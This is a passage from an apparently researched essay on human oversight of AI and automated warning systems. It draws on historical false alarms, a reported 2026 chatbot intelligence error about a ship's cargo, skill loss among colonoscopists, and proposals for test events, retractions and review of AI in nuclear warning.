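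These replies don't settle what to do when nobody has tested the overseers. Green would not let the agency proceed, whereas the AI Act allows a deployer to proceed if it meets the Act's other requirements and can argue that its staff are competent. Green has the better argument where errors are hard to see afterwards, as in bail or hiring, because an untested overseer could fail for years without anyone noticing. His case is weaker where mistakes come to light quickly and staff can check them against other evidence. More commonly, people assume that a human check is a "panacea" and that nobody need worry about the AI any more, an attitude that a speaker named Walter criticised in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

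### Teaching people how the system fails

Hawley wanted Patriot crews to learn when and why their computer went wrong, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act now requires something similar of AI providers. The best evidence that this knowledge helps comes from people who already had it. In June 1980, for example, NORAD's officers suspected the equipment because the screens at different command posts did not match.

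Knowing about a fault can also mislead operators. The Three Mile Island crew and the Sukhoi captain had each learned about a fault without learning how to tell it from a real emergency. It would probably be safer to teach each fault together with a check that can tell them apart, such as comparing the drain pipe's temperature with its usual level or finding the height of the nearest summit on a chart. No experiment has compared these two ways of teaching in these settings, so this is an inference from a few accidents.

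The training also depends on the developer's honesty, and a developer may hesitate to give customers a long list of its product's mistakes. An instructor has to revise the list whenever the product changes.

### Corroboration that is really independent

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026), a CNN story reposted by nuclear-news, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

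The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, the kind that military officials trust, and sent it out.

One chatbot had interpreted both kinds of source behind the claim, so a single mistake was enough to make the whole report wrong. A reader could still easily have thought the claim well corroborated, because it drew on two kinds of source. The standard format may also have hidden any sign of doubt in the chatbot's original answer.

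The account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", which is that person's opinion of the risk. Lillis and Cohen do not say whether the late check was routine or done on somebody's own initiative, so it is unclear whether anyone departed from procedure. They report that the American government has no single standard for verifying the output of its AI tools.

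Even a small overlap in faults makes corroboration much weaker. In the example near the start, agreement from a second independent sensor raised the probability of a real event from 1% to about 50%. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms instead had a cause that always triggered the second one too, the second sensor's chance of repeating a false alarm would rise from 1% to about 11%, and its agreement would raise the probability of a real event to only about 8%.

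The overlap in errors between AI models may be larger than a tenth. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that on one public leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Because models share errors, asking a second chatbot is a poor substitute for reading the ship's manifest.

Real corroboration takes money, as with the Soviet Union's extra satellite, or time, as with Strategic Air Command's comparison rule. For a ship at sea, an hour spent on the original documents would have been a small burden by comparison. A sensible rule would be that nobody takes an irreversible step based on an AI-written report until someone has checked the underlying evidence without the AI.

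### Test events in live work

People miss rare things partly because they are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Threats are even rarer in airport baggage, so many airports use software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. The screener learns within seconds whether the object was a test.

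Overseers of AI could work in the same way, with managers planting wrong outputs among the genuine ones. The main benefit may be a more precise estimate of the share of errors overseers catch. Suppose an overseer checks 20,000 outputs a year, 20 of them seriously wrong, and catches 70% of the errors. Even if managers learned of all 20, they could estimate the catch rate only to within about 20 percentage points. With 400 planted errors, they could estimate it to within about 4.5 points. That would give them the evidence Green asks for.

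But the planted errors would outnumber the real ones by 20 to one, so an overseer who found a mistake would usually be right to assume it was a test. If people treat tests less seriously, this could create a new cry-wolf effect. Planted errors also need to resemble the system's real mistakes, or overseers will get good at spotting the wrong kind of error. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. This was partly because people had become readier to report a target, which also produces more false alarms.

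Test events can be dangerous if they are mistaken for real ones, as in NORAD's alarm of November 1979 and the Soviet alarm of January 1978. Baggage screening avoids this problem because the software reveals each test before anyone evacuates a terminal. A missile-defence crew may fire within seconds, so test warnings there would have to be run on equipment that cannot launch.

### Authorised departures and what happens afterwards

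An organisation that uses AI could write a rule like 10 CFR 50.54(x), under which American nuclear plants may depart from certain requirements in an emergency with a senior operator's approval. Judging by the cases compared, an operator could act alone if the departure is easy to reverse and nobody else is relying on the prescribed response, as when a nurse delays fluids for a few minutes to call a doctor. A departure that fires a missile or could undo another crew's manoeuvre would need a second person's approval, or would not be allowed at all. This division is based on a handful of incidents whose outcomes are already known, so an organisation should test it in simulators before adopting it.

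Requiring approval before an operator departs from procedure takes time, and an approver who is too busy or too deferential adds only delay. Reviewing the departure afterwards is open to hindsight bias, and one remedy is to have reviewers judge the decision before they learn the outcome.

People will report their departures only if they expect fair treatment. American pilots can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. A pilot who deliberately departs from a rule has to rely instead on the emergency powers of a captain, so the scheme provides little protection for the decisions in which expertise matters most.

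Telling overseers whether their overrides were correct would give them the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think people need to develop sound intuition. The feedback must also cover a random sample of the outputs they accepted, or they will learn about their needless overrides but not about the errors they missed.

Some overrides can never be checked against an outcome. If a bank employee overrides an AI's recommendation and refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank could learn more by following the AI in a few randomly chosen cases and accepting some bad loans, but it would be unethical for a hospital to do the same with sepsis. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for loans, because a borrower may take years to default, whereas a sepsis case resolves in days. The Act requires the period to suit the system's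 purpose, so a regulator could ask for longer.

### A prepared way to take back an alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false warning on their phones that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The correction reached them 38 minutes later.

Federal investigators traced the alert to an unannounced exercise at the state's emergency management agency. A supervisor played the staff a recording that contained both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill." Other officers understood that it was an exercise, but the one who sent the alert later said he had believed the attack was real. If so, he was following procedure, and the software let him warn the whole state once he clicked to confirm.

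Within about five minutes the agency knew there was no missile and had cancelled the alert. The cancellation stopped more phones from receiving it but did not tell people already hiding in bathtubs and storm drains that they were safe. The agency had no correction message ready, and its staff consulted federal officials about how to send one. They posted a correction on social media after 13 minutes, but many of those affected would not have seen it. Afterwards the agency began requiring two people to send an alert and prepared a retraction message.

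The Pentagon's duty officer had a similar problem in June 1980, when he called a threat assessment conference to end a false alarm. In both cases the people in charge had to improvise a way to end the alarm, although they had a practised way to raise it.

Like Hawaii's cancellation, the stop button that Article 14 calls for halts the system without recalling what it has already sent. The false report on the Chinese ship had circulated across the military by the time anyone doubted it, so every recipient would have needed the correction too. Preparing a retraction takes little effort, and the main danger is that someone retracts a true warning by mistake, which is a good reason to require a second person for this step as well.

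### Losing the skill to depart

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can damage the expertise it depends on. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave operators the parts they could not automate, which are usually the hardest. Operators must also take over when the machine fails, although people lose skills they do not use and struggle to monitor a screen for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

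She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so they had skills that their successors would never acquire. The Allegheny staff were in the same position, having screened calls before the tool arrived. Similarly, CNN's sources thought that young analysts in military intelligence were more likely to trust AI tools uncritically. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that experienced analysts may also be discouraged from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions.

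The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Four centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

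| Examinations without AI | Number | Found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 22.4% |

The difference of six percentage points means doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that doctors who got used to the AI became less attentive without it.

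Other explanations are possible. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, though the difference remained after adjustment for several known factors. The doctors were also busier in the later period, and fatigue may have made them miss more. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in that period, including 734 with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Three months is too short to show whether the effect grows, levels off or disappears with a little practice. The study gives good reason to worry about lost skill and to measure it elsewhere, but one observational comparison cannot establish how large the loss is.

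The obvious remedy is for doctors to work regularly without the AI. Airlines similarly encourage pilots to fly by hand in good conditions. But patients examined without the AI lose whatever help it would have given. A hospital could limit this loss by letting the doctor search first and then showing what the AI found, which would also give the doctor immediate feedback. However, this takes longer, and a doctor who knows that the AI will check the picture afterwards may still look less carefully.

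### When the model changes or its errors look plausible

Sensor faults often last for years. An officer at Serpukhov-15 who learned about reflected sunlight in 1983 could expect the same problem every autumn until engineers fixed it. But a company may replace an AI model several times a year, and each replacement can change the pattern of mistakes that overseers have learned.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019) showed how an update can make a system more accurate but the people who use it less accurate. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the overseer catches 80% of errors of a familiar kind and none of the unfamiliar ones.

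| Per 1,000 cases | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors | 100 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar errors | 0 | 40 |
| All errors by the model | 100 | 60 |
| Errors the overseer catches | 80 | 16 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 44 |

The new model makes 40% fewer mistakes, but more than twice as many mistakes reach the patient or customer as before. Bansal and colleagues propose measuring compatibility, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 860 out of 900, or about 96%. Developers can train a model to keep this figure high, but the model may be less accurate as a result. A deployer could instead run both models side by side for a while and show overseers the cases on which they differ. The overseer in the example would presumably learn the new errors eventually, though perhaps not before the next update.

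Plausible errors are a more serious problem. Chatbots' mistakes are more like NORAD's realistic simulated attack of November 1979 than the senseless numbers of June 1980. A chatbot writes a false statement about a ship's cargo as fluently as a true one, so an expert will find few signs of the error in the wording. The same Defense One article describes research at Wharton in which people who used chatbots spent less and less time checking the answers and sometimes followed answers they knew were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender".

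Expertise in a system's faults probably survives an update only in part. An overseer who has learned what one model's mistakes look like will have to learn again after the update. Knowledge of the circumstances in which such models tend to fail, such as when the source documents are incomplete or the subject is obscure, may carry over. This is a guess, since few researchers have followed the same overseers through several updates. Knowledge of the subject itself should last longest, because an analyst who can read a shipping manifest can find out that a chatbot has misread one without knowing anything about the chatbot.

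### AI in nuclear warning

American commanders have proposed using AI to process nuclear warning data, but not to decide on a launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help leaders make decisions but must never make the decisions for them. Software could combine satellite and radar data faster than people can, giving a president a little more time.

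The statement by Biden and Xi would not prevent this, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who decided alone, based on a warning that software had assembled and interpreted, would still satisfy it. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a person "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to carrying it out. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. A later government can change these policies.

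Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train such software on. They would have to use simulations based on the same doctrine that led Petrov to expect hundreds of missiles. A model trained on these simulations could miss an attack that planners had not imagined, or give a false alarm when unusual sunlight resembled a simulated attack.

Bainbridge's irony applies strongly here. Around 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held about 2,500 routine conferences a year on doubtful data. If software had resolved 99% of these without involving the officers, about 25 a year would have been left, spread across all the shifts. These would have been the cases that most resembled an attack, and they would have reached the officers after passing the software's checks. Unlike Petrov, most officers would probably trust an alert more because it had passed so many checks.

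Filtering could still be worthwhile, since every false alarm could also lead to a disastrous mistake. Officers could keep up their skills by working through the filtered-out alarms on separate equipment. They would also need direct access to the satellite and radar data, because a commander who sees only the software's summary cannot check it independently.

Governments could examine these arrangements in a fail-safe review, in which they inspect their own nuclear forces and warning systems for ways that an accident, a false warning or sabotage could lead to a launch. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence law for fiscal year 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, wants the other nuclear-armed states to conduct their own. Reviewers could run a simulated attack as realistic as the one of November 1979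 through an isolated copy of the AI system and see whether the officers on duty could still discover that it was false. Each government would inspect itself and keep most of the results secret, so other countries would have to trust that it had fixed the problems it found.
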